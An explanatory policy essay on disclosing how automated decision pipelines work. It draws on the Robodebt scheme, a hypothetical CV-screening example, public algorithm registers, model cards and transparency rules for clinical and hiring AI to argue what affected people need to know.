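The averaging in step 4 was the main fault. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income while on benefits. The system would spread their annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. Even though every input was correct, they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight they were out of work.

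Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, points out in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. In 2014, before the scheme began, DHS found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

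Averaging was not always wrong. Before Robodebt, DHS had used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income had been steady. Matching benefit records against tax data also predated Robodebt, which changed what came before and after these steps.

| Stage | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment | Some 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
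| First check | A compliance officer examined the file and contacted the recipient | A letter sent the recipient to a website |
| Finding out what the person earned each fortnight | DHS could require the employer to provide details | The recipient had to provide them, sometimes for work five years earlier |
| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless DHS accepted other information |

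Robodebt treated a mismatch as grounds for a debt, whereas the old process had treated it as a reason to investigate. Murray and colleagues quote the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the main online phase. Other faults therefore went uncorrected too. For instance, the system could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

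From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging. Mortgage Business reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

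#### What a description would have changed

The debt notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debts. DHS could have added one sentence about the process: "You sent us no payslips, so we divided your annual income equally among all 26 fortnights." Anyone who had worked for only part of the year could then have spotted the mistake. A reason alone, such as "You declared no income for this fortnight, but you earned A$1,000", might not have helped much, because the recipient would have known that it was false but not where the figure came from.

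Some recipients needed that sentence before they replied to the first letter. They logged on, saw the correct total for the year and confirmed it. DHS hadn't warned them that it would then average the total and might raise a debt. If they had known, they could have given the dates when they worked.

But a clear description would not have stopped the scheme by itself. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister explaining that averaging produced inaccurate debts. The press reported many examples. Ministers defended the scheme, and it continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. Even recipients who understood the fault needed old payslips to disprove a debt, and DHS's website had told people to keep payslips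 for only six months.

People who could have intervened were also denied a proper description of the system. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. *Operation Myrtleford* cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

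The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, how any automated decision process works, make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and give people a clear path to a review. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS. The Commission evidently found a description of the steps useful for its own work, since its *Publications* include maps by the consultancy Deloitte of how data moved between the tax office and DHS, and how DHS used it to raise debts, before and during the scheme.

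### Are the reasons for a decision enough?

A sceptic could reply that affected people need good reasons for a decision, and that a process diagram adds nothing they can use. If an employer tells an applicant that its system found no forklift licence in the CV, the applicant can send the licence, get one or look for other work. Knowing that a parser ran before a scoring model doesn't give the applicant any more options.

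The sceptic is right about most rejected applicants. In the example, the parser reads 770 of the 800 CVs below the cut-off correctly. Those applicants gain more from a specific reason than from an account of the steps, as does someone who accepts the facts but disputes the criterion, for example because the job doesn't involve driving a forklift.

Employers can also expose a faulty step without mentioning it if they give specific reasons, such as a recorded four months of experience. If they always quoted the data they had relied on, the 30 would need a description of the process much less.

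The objection fails where the faulty step produces the reason. The scoring model has no access to the original CV, so it can only give reasons based on the fields it receives. If the employer summarises its output as "insufficient experience", that reason sounds like a judgement about the applicant and hides the parser's mistake.

A faulty summary is harder to detect. If the language model leaves out the applicant's forklift licence, the recruiter can honestly say they rejected the applicant for not having one. The applicant then finds the licence in both the CV and the parsed fields. Unless they know the recruiter read only a summary, they have no reason to ask to see it, and will probably conclude that the recruiter was careless.

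Robodebt shows that quoting the data may not be enough either. The system created the A$1,000 in the earlier example by dividing an annual total from the tax office, rather than taking it from a payslip or an employer. A recipient could deny earning A$1,000, but an official could point to the annual total, which was accurate. Both would have to know about the averaging to settle the matter.

In other Robodebt cases, "You did not respond to our letter" would have been a correct reason for the debt. DHS contacted former recipients at whatever postal address or online account it had on file, often years after they had stopped claiming. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. Only an account of the steps would have revealed that DHS had not checked whether the letter arrived before averaging the person's income.

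The reason given for a decision also concerns only one person, even when a faulty step has affected everyone who passed through it. Each of the 30 applicants could read "insufficient experience" as a judgment of their own career. A trade union that knew the employer used a parser could ask how often it fails and whether anyone checks a sample of the rejected CVs.

### How much detail is enough to locate an error

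A description is detailed enough if someone who knows that a fact about them is wrong can work out where the mistake might have entered, and whether a later step could have caught it. For each step, this usually requires four pieces of information:

- what data goes in;
- what comes out;
- what happens to people who do not pass;
- whether a member of staff checks the result before the next step.

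An applicant doesn't need to know the programming language or which servers the software runs on. The description also doesn't have to list every program separately. If one tool extracts dates and another converts them into years of experience, "software calculates your years of experience from your CV" is enough for an applicant to know what to check.

Deployers should explain any step where a system fills a gap with an assumption. "We compare your declared income with tax office data" would have described both Robodebt and the process DHS had used for years. It would have left out the important detail, which was what Robodebt did when it lacked fortnightly figures. If the parser leaves an unreadable date blank and the scoring model treats the blank as no experience, the applicant needs to know about that rule more than about the rest of the scoring.

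### The UK's register

Some governments publish descriptions of their systems in public registers. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* sets out what public bodies should publish about tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with people directly. Its guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes a fictional council that uses software to allocate school places. The fields most relevant to architecture are these:

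| Field | What the public body describes | Entry in the school example |
|---|---|---|
| Process integration | How the tool fits into the decision | The tool recommends places, and staff review them before families hear the result |
| Human decisions and review | What people check and what they can change | Staff and schools check the allocations, and officers can override them |
| Appeals and review | How someone can challenge the result | Families have two weeks to appeal, and officers handle the appeals |
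| System architecture | How the tool is organised, from inputs to outputs | A link to a diagram |
| Models | Each model in the tool | One model estimates travel times and passes them to another, which allocates places |
| Model version | The version in use | v4.1 |
| Maintenance | How often the body reviews the tool | Every year, before it allocates places |

People can use these fields to find some errors. A parent who knows only that another child lived closer might check the distance on a map. If the parent also read the entry on models, they would learn that a model had estimated the journey time, and could compare the estimate with the bus timetable.

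The guidance also deals sensibly with software like the parser. A tool that turns images into text would usually fall outside the standard if an archive used it to digitise old documents, but it might be covered if a public service used it to read application forms, because poor recognition of some people's handwriting could affect their chances. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks could exclude a similar tool from the duty to explain.

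However, this information is not very easy for an affected person to find. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has one summary sheet for the general public and puts the steps, models and checks in eight further sheets, aimed mainly at specialists such as journalists and researchers. A record also describes the tool in general, so a parent would have to know which tool the council had used and then look it up.

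Central government departments have had to use the standard since a phased introduction began in March 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the register held 59 records on 8 May 2025, of which 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months. The records range from a tool that issues energy bill rebates automatically to the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast. The total does not give a compliance rate, because the Government Digital Service did not say how many tools should have had a record by then. It listed completing the outstanding records as a goal for the following year.

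### Canada's register

Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied the entries for all 409 systems, which belonged to 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. They counted features such as who had developed each system and who used it, then coded the written descriptions for what they revealed about the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the judgement left to staff. One researcher did the initial coding and resolved doubtful cases with the other three. The team did not measure how consistently separate coders would classify the entries, and did not study the systems in use.

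The register's fields include a system's purpose, users, capabilities, data sources and developer. The study mentions no field for the order of the steps or human review. Departments often wrote that a tool connected to existing databases or case-tracking software, but did not explain how staff would receive, pass on and check its results. They rarely described training. Many entries on tools that classify or summarise material did not mention that the tools could make mistakes, and 24.4% of entries did not specify the data used.

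Many of these omissions may matter little to the public. Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems, and many of the systems are tools for searching, translating or drafting documents. The omissions are more serious for systems such as Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and produces ranked matches. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the matches, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag automatically leads to further screening or an officer may ignore it.

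Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used in processing visa and permit applications. No entry has that name, so an applicant who searched by name would not find it, though the department may have described the tool under another name. The study does not count how many entries leave out human review, so it is better evidence of the kinds of omission than of how common they are.

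### When the system changes

A correct description can soon become wrong if the system changes. Services Australia lists four versions of Robodebt between early 2015 and late 2019, the first of which was a manual process. Someone who disputed a 2016 debt in 2019 would have needed to know how the system worked when it raised the debt. Murray-Rust and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a system stays the same while people examine it.

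The employer in the hiring example might start checking a sample of rejected CVs in June, after complaints. If it simply updates its web page, an applicant it rejected in March will read about a check that did not exist when the system processed their application. They might then decide a parsing error was unlikely and not ask for their data.

To prevent this, the employer could date each description, keep the old versions online and link every rejection email to the version that applied. It would need a new version when it changed the order of the steps, the cut-off, the data sources, the checks or the rules for filling in missing information, but not for every software update.

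## Naming the component models

A dated description of the pipeline would tell an applicant that "a language model" wrote the summary the recruiter read, but not which model. If researchers found, for example, that one version tends to leave vocational licences out of long CVs, an applicant who knew the employer used that version would have a good reason to ask for their summary. Without the name, they wouldn't know that the finding might apply to them, however much the developer had published about the model.

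In the hiring example, three companies might have contributed to each summary. A developer trains the language model and publishes a document about its tests and limits. A software company rents access to the model, adds instructions for summarising CVs, and sells the result as, say, CV Digest. The employer buys CV Digest and connects it to its recruitment system. The rejection email mentions neither the product nor the model.

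### What model cards and system cards contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to state who had made the model and which version it was, along with its purpose, data and test results. They also asked for separate results for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. They intended the cards mostly for professionals, such as software developers and policymakers, but hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies.

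A system card describes a whole AI product, including its safeguards and tests of how its parts work together. Developers of leading language models usually publish one with each major release. A card can be over a hundred pages long, with many pages on dangerous misuse such as cyberattacks, so an applicant would probably find little about summarising CVs.

Neither document can describe what other companies later do with the model:

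| Question about a summary | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Who made the model, and which version is it? | The developer, in the model card |
| How well did the model perform, and for which groups of people? | The developer, in the model card |
| What safeguards does the developer's own product have? | The developer, in the system card |
| What instructions did the model receive along with the CV? | The company that sells CV Digest |
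| Did the recruiter read the CV as well as the summary? | The employer |

The developer can't answer the last two questions because it usually writes its cards before anyone has built CV Digest. The employer could write a system card for its own pipeline, but that would closely resemble the description of the steps discussed above, with the models' names added.

### Where the name gets lost

Information about the model has to pass from the developer to the software company, then to the employer, and finally to the applicant. The law covers the first two steps better than the last. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, though it exempts many models that anyone can download. Colorado's draft rules for "midstream developers" would also get documentation to the deployer. Neither requires the employer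 to pass it on to applicants. Even Colorado's duty to disclose a tool's name, version and developer may apply only to the branded product, not to the models inside it.

The software company may want to keep the model secret because some customers would rent it directly if they knew that CV Digest was a well-known model with a page of instructions. Its contracts may therefore forbid an employer that knows the model's name from disclosing it.

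Downloadable models are even harder to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. After two or three such steps, an employer might honestly say it doesn't know which model it uses.

The model behind a name can also change. Developers often offer an online model under both a fixed version name, which usually includes a date, and a general name that always refers to the newest version. If CV Digest uses the general name, its summaries may change without any action by the software company or the employer.

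In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured such a change by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but software that expected bare code would have failed. Those versions are out of date, but a pipeline can still break in the same way. If a new version of a parser's model writes "March 2019" where the old one wrote "2019-03", the next program may discard the date.

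Some products also divide their requests among several models to save money. Suppose CV Digest sends 160 of the 200 CVs to a small, cheap model and the 40 longest to a larger one, and the small model omits an important qualification from 5% of its summaries. That would affect about 8 applicants. An employer that recorded which model summarized each CV could recheck only those 160. Without that record, it would have to recheck all 200, and applicants could not tell from a notice naming both models which one had summarized their CV.

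### How good the published information is

An applicant who did learn the model's name could look for its model card. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers at Stanford and Hugging Face analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models. Most widely downloaded models had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately correlated with higher weekly downloads. This is some evidence that people choosing a model value documentation, but it is little evidence about people whom a model has assessed.

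The gaps tend to be in the parts that would help an applicant most. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on the same platform. Over 90% covered the model's architecture (here, the internal structure of a single model), computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can make sense of a model's outputs, and about 60% listed uses for which the model was unsuitable. If a card ruled out employment decisions, a rejected applicant would have a strong argument against an employer that used the model for one.

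Large developers have become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer withdrew information. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect effort spent on the index.

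The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, which the index attributes to an incentive to avoid a low score but not to stand out. The business-focused companies may have scored higher because corporate customers ask for documentation before they buy. Job applicants are not customers of any company in this chain, so they have no similar leverage.

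Another project, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), documents finished products built on such models. In it, Casper, Bailey and colleagues catalogued AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. They used public information and correspondence with developers to record each agent's components, such as the underlying model. They found plenty of information on what the agents could do, but little on safety and risk management. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents in more depth, with separate categories for evaluation and safety. An index like this can reveal the model inside a popular product even if the deployer never mentions it, but it can't show which product a particular employer has bought.

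### The US rule on clinical tools

The United States has tried requiring such documentation in healthcare. In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for health-record software, finalised a transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first such federal requirement. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance.

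HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the information had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. The information was meant for the software's users, so patients would normally have depended on a clinician or hospital to pass any of it on.

*Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined what 35 developers had published about risk analysis, mitigation, governance and eight other attributes. All 35 held certification, but their reports were inconsistent and often incomplete.

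After about a year, ONC proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider deregulation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still ends the requirement for source attributes on 28 December 2026. The duty to manage the risks of predictive tools ends with it, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole rule, of which the documentation is one part.

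#### Did clinicians read it?

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the documentation during care. The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents specialists in health data, acknowledged in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) that physicians "may not always access the information". But it added that they would be more likely to distrust a tool's advice if the information weren't there.

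AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians rated information on how an AI's performance is monitored as useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. But physicians who rate information as useful in a survey may not open it on a busy ward.

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* suggests why clinicians might not read information about an AI system. In interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, participants warned that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand information that is hard to reach or poorly structured. Clinicians complained about developers' jargon. Participants wanted the information inside the software, in statistical terms that doctors already know, such as false positives. The study included too few interviews to measure how common these problems are.

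According to AMIA, the more important readers were the hospital committees that decide which tools to buy and how staff should use them. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, some for this reason. A committee could use the documentation to compare products and later check whether a tool performed as its supplier had promised.

ONC had also found "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement improved patient care. AMIA replied that one year was too short a trial, and that ONC couldn't tell whether the idea had failed or developers had carried it out badly. The incomplete reports from certified developers support AMIA's second point, but they don't show that better documentation would have helped. The benefit to hospitals therefore remains plausible but unmeasured.

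A rejected applicant is even less likely than a clinician to read a model card, since they have no medical or technical reason to know such documents and may never use the tool again. Employers are more like the hospital committees. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. An employer could do the same with CV Digest, and would then learn of changes it might otherwise miss.

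### What a name would allow people to do

The most direct benefit is that people could match a known defect to a decision about them. Suppose the developer of the scoring model announces that version 3.2 treated parental leave as unemployment and that version 3.3 corrects this. An applicant who had taken parental leave and knew that version 3.2 had scored them could ask the employer to run the application again. If they knew only that "a scoring model" had ranked them, they could not tell from the announcement whether the error applied to them.

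Naming the model could also change how people interpret repeated rejections. Ten employers might reject an applicant because they all used the same scoring model and it misread the same line of the CV each time. Unless the employers named the model, the applicant could not discover this and might reasonably conclude that their application was weak.

Names also help people with the same problem find each other. In the earlier example, a faulty parser excluded about 6 deserving applicants from the top 200 for each vacancy. If 50 employers each used that parser for one vacancy, it would affect about 300 people, but each employer would get a handful of complaints at most. A trade union that could see that all 50 employers used the same version might notice the pattern.

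Naming only a large platform may not be specific enough. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday said that most of the employers in question had not switched on the disputed AI features. If each employer had named the features it used, applicants could have worked out before going to court which of them the disputed features might have affected.

Finally, someone might object to a supplier for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They may distrust how the company handles data, disapprove of its other customers, or not want a firm from a particular country to be involved. They need to know the supplier's name more than the model's test results.

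### Chinese models in American products

Objections of this last kind became a political dispute in 2026. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its case studies were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

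Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

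The committees found such use widespread but hard to track. Companies can download the models for free, so spending is a poor measure of use. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed parts of the report and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

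The chairs present this mainly as a question of national security and dependence on China. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Chinese industry experts who called an earlier stage of the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but a customer may want to know which model they are dealing with regardless of which side is right.

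An Airbnb guest who objects to Chinese suppliers on principle would learn what they need from the model's name. But a guest worried that their messages go to China might draw the wrong conclusion from the name "Qwen", because Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. That guest would need to know who runs the model and where, as well as who trained it.

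The committees also argue that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If they are right, a model's origin is worth disclosing even when the model passes its tests, because passing doesn't rule out a problem. But origin alone is weak evidence about any one product. It would give a guest grounds to ask what further checks Airbnb had made, but wouldn't show that the assistant had treated the guest badly.

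According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials". A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, so an AI version would presumably list a system's component models. It could help an employer that doesn't know what CV Digest contains, but whether the employer should show the list to applicants is a separate question.

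Judging by DoorDash's 25 model families, the full list would often be too long for the public. Many of a large company's models, such as those that help its programmers write code, may have no effect on the person reading. A customer complaining about a refund needs the name of the model that assessed the refund, and would struggle to find it among dozens of others.

Disclosure may not lead to quick changes. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A customer who objected to the model would probably have to accept it for that time or use another service.

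### What a name leaves out

A model's name would mean very little to most applicants. They may recognise a famous chatbot, but "a gradient-boosted ranking model, version 3.2" would only add a technical phrase to the rejection email. The name becomes useful when it leads to something else, such as a known defect, other affected people or a document they can understand, though few people will look for any of these after an ordinary rejection.

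The same model can also behave differently in two deployments. Suppose two employers use the same language model to summarise CVs. The first instructs it to list every licence, qualification and employment date, while the second asks for "two lively sentences on what makes this person stand out". The second employer's summaries will omit details such as a forklift licence far more often, although both employers could truthfully disclose the same model name and link to the same model card. An applicant would learn more from the instructions than from the model's name.

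Test results on a model card may not apply to the employer's use of the model. A parser might extract 97% of employment dates correctly from English-language CVs for office jobs, but do much worse on the multilingual CVs that a warehouse operator receives. If the employer quotes the 97%, applicants may trust the parser more than they should. A well-known brand can have a similar effect, since "our system uses one of the world's leading AI models" sounds like a guarantee of fair treatment.

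An applicant who has read about a scandal involving a model may make the opposite mistake and blame the model for a rejection when the employer only used it to check spelling. Deployers can reduce both risks by stating next to the model's name what it does in the pipeline, and by giving any test results from their own use of it.

### Readers who can use a version number

A model's name is much more useful to journalists, lawyers and auditors than to most applicants, provided it comes with the exact version and the dates of use.

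A journalist could rent the same version of the language model and ask it to summarise pairs of CVs that differ in one respect, such as a foreign-sounding name or a gap in employment. If the summaries were consistently less favourable to one group, the journalist could look for employers that had used the model. This test would only show how the model behaves under the journalist's instructions. To show that a particular employer's summaries had the same fault, the journalist would need CV Digest's instructions or a sample of real summaries.

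A lawyer could use the model's name to work out which company holds the relevant documents and which other employers bought the same product. The version number could also help show what the supplier knew and when. If a model card published in January warned that the model performed poorly on CVs with employment gaps, the employer would find it harder to claim in June that the problem was unforeseeable. The warning wouldn't prove that the model had caused any particular rejection.

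An auditor trying to reproduce one summary would need the most detail: the original CV, the version of the model, the instructions and the settings. Even this might not be enough, because language models can give different answers to the same request, and developers eventually withdraw old versions of the models they run online. The employer should therefore keep each summary with the name of the model that produced it.

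The employer doesn't have to put all of this in the rejection email. It could write something like the following, in which the product and model are invented:

> A language model summarised your CV, and our recruiter read the summary. We used CV Digest 2.3, which runs on the model Larkspur 4 (February version). Our website explains what we ask the model to do and lists the versions we used earlier.

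Most applicants would need only the first sentence. The second would take a few seconds to read, and if they forwarded the email to a union representative or lawyer, that person could use it to start looking for others in the same position.

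## Disclosing where people take part

An employer could tell an applicant "our recruiter read the summary" or "a recruiter reviews applications". The two sound similar, but the first is more specific. In the hiring example, the second statement is true for 200 applicants and false for 800. Even for the 200, it overstates the review, because the recruiter may never open their CVs.

### Five human roles

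Companies use phrases like "human involvement" and "human in the loop" to describe very different tasks. The table adds three of these tasks to the hiring example, with invented numbers.

| Role | In the hiring example | Applications a person looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the cut-off | A manager decides that 200 applications go forward | None |
| Reviewing each output | The recruiter reads a summary of every application above the cut-off | 200 |
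| Reviewing a sample | An employee reads some of the rejected CVs after each round | 40 of the 800 |
| Hearing appeals | An employee rereads the CV of anyone who complains | Perhaps 10 |
| Doing work presented as automatic | The parser's supplier pays people to type in dates that the software can't read | Perhaps 100 |

The manager who sets the cut-off has more influence over the 800 than anyone else, yet knows nothing about them. Based on that one choice, an employer could truthfully say that "people control every stage of our hiring".

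Checking a sample helps future applicants more than current ones. If the parser has garbled 30 of the 800 rejected CVs, a random sample of 40 has about a four in five chance of including at least one, so the employer would probably discover the fault within a round or two. But each of the 30 applicants affected has only a 1 in 20 chance that anyone reads their CV. If the employer tells them "we regularly check our system's decisions", they shouldn't assume that somebody checked the decision about them.

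Appeals help only people who suspect a mistake and complain. Where people secretly do the software's work, applicants have the opposite misunderstanding. They think a machine read their employment history when a stranger at another company read it.

### What a precise statement would contain

A useful statement about human review would cover five things:

- which cases a person looks at, and which nobody does;
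- what the reviewer sees, such as the CV, a summary or only a score;
- roughly how long the reviewer spends on each case;
- whether the reviewer can overrule the system, and in which direction;
- how often reviewers do so.

For the hiring example, it might read:

> Our recruiter reads a one-paragraph summary of each of the 200 highest-ranked applications, spending about 40 seconds on each on average. They can open the CV, and did so for one application in eight last year. A third of the people they invited had ranked below 20th. Nobody reads the applications ranked below 200th, and the recruiter cannot bring one back into consideration.

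This recruiter can overrule the model only by rejecting people it ranked highly. They cannot advance someone it ranked 201st, so their judgement does not protect the 800.

The rate at which reviewers overrule a system is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate could mean that the system is good or that the reviewers approve whatever it produces. The rate is more informative when the system's error rate is also known. If tests show that the parser garbles 3% of CVs, employees assigned to compare its output with the originals should find about 30 garbled CVs in 1,000 applications. If they report none, the comparison is either ineffective or not being done.

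Publishing review times could also turn into surveillance of the reviewers. A team-wide average would give applicants the information they need without exposing a particular recruiter.

An employer can only write such a statement if it keeps records. The comment that Contestability published on Colorado's draft rules asks for records of what human reviewers actually considered, since an invitation to appeal is of little use if nobody can establish what happened the first time.

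### Why the law turns on the human role

Employers have a legal incentive to overstate the human role in decisions made with AI. Several duties to inform people apply only when the human contributed little, so a company that persuades a regulator that its recruiters make the decisions may have to disclose much less.

#### Scores that others rely on

A company might hope to avoid the GDPR's stronger rights over solely automated decisions by having an employee glance at each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which later ruled in CK's case, made this harder with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*.

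SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

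The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the result. It considered "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability. The calculation was automatic. It also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the logic, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't provide it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

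The same gap could arise in hiring. Suppose an outside company scores applicants and a recruiter looks at every score before sending rejections. If the recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, the company has probably made an automated decision and has to explain it, but it probably hasn't if the recruiter rejects only half of them. The Court did not set a percentage above which a score counts as a decision. An applicant's rights may depend on how often recruiters depart from the score, which the applicant cannot know unless somebody discloses it.

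The judgment is less helpful to the 180 people whom the recruiter rejected after reading a summary, because the recruiter did not follow their high scores. An applicant could argue that a recruiter who reads only an AI-written summary draws strongly on it. But the Court was ruling on a probability value, and applying the judgment to a paragraph of text would extend it considerably.

#### California's three-part test

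Under the test of human involvement in California's regulations, which Zweifel-Keegan and the National Law Review both set out, there must be a person who:

1. knows how to interpret and use the tool's output;
2. reviews and analyses the output, and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

In its response to public comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency confirms that the rules are not limited to AI. The employment law firm Littler notes that even a simple filter that screens out applicants without a certificate may be covered.

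The recruiter in the example can interpret a summary and has the authority to invite or reject. Whether the recruiter meets the second part of the test is less certain, because someone who never opens the CV has arguably not analysed "any other information" that is relevant. If the recruiter still meets the test, the regulations do not require the employer to tell the 200 about this step.

This makes sense where the review is real, because a person has decided those applications. But the employer first judges whether its own recruiters pass, and applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to question that judgement. The three parts also include no minimum time per case and no measure of how often reviewers change the result.

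#### Colorado's presumption

Colorado instead presumes that the tool mattered. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out the two standards on which the state sought comments in August. They differ in what they count as a minimal ("de minimis") factor, which does not bring a decision under the act.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is minimal if | its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
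| Other, more important factors | do not by themselves make the output minimal | may make the output minimal if they played a significantly larger role |
| Questions about the human | Did they see the primary evidence or only the output? Was their judgement independent? | Did they analyse other information? Did they have the knowledge and authority to decide? |

According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), Standard 2 would make it easier for businesses to show that a tool falls outside the act. Crenshaw says the October draft adopted Standard 2, which the US Chamber of Commerce supported.

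Under both standards, the presumption could apply to a score that the decision-maker never saw, if the deployer used it to decide what the decision-maker would see. It could therefore apply to the scores of the 800 applicants, which no recruiter looked at, because those scores kept their applications from reaching a recruiter.

SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked Colorado to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. The request is reasonable if it covers only software that sends doubtful cases to a person and rejects nobody. If it also covered a cut-off that picks 200 of 1,000 applications for a recruiter to review, the remaining 800 applicants could lose their right to an explanation because the recruiter reviewed the other 200.

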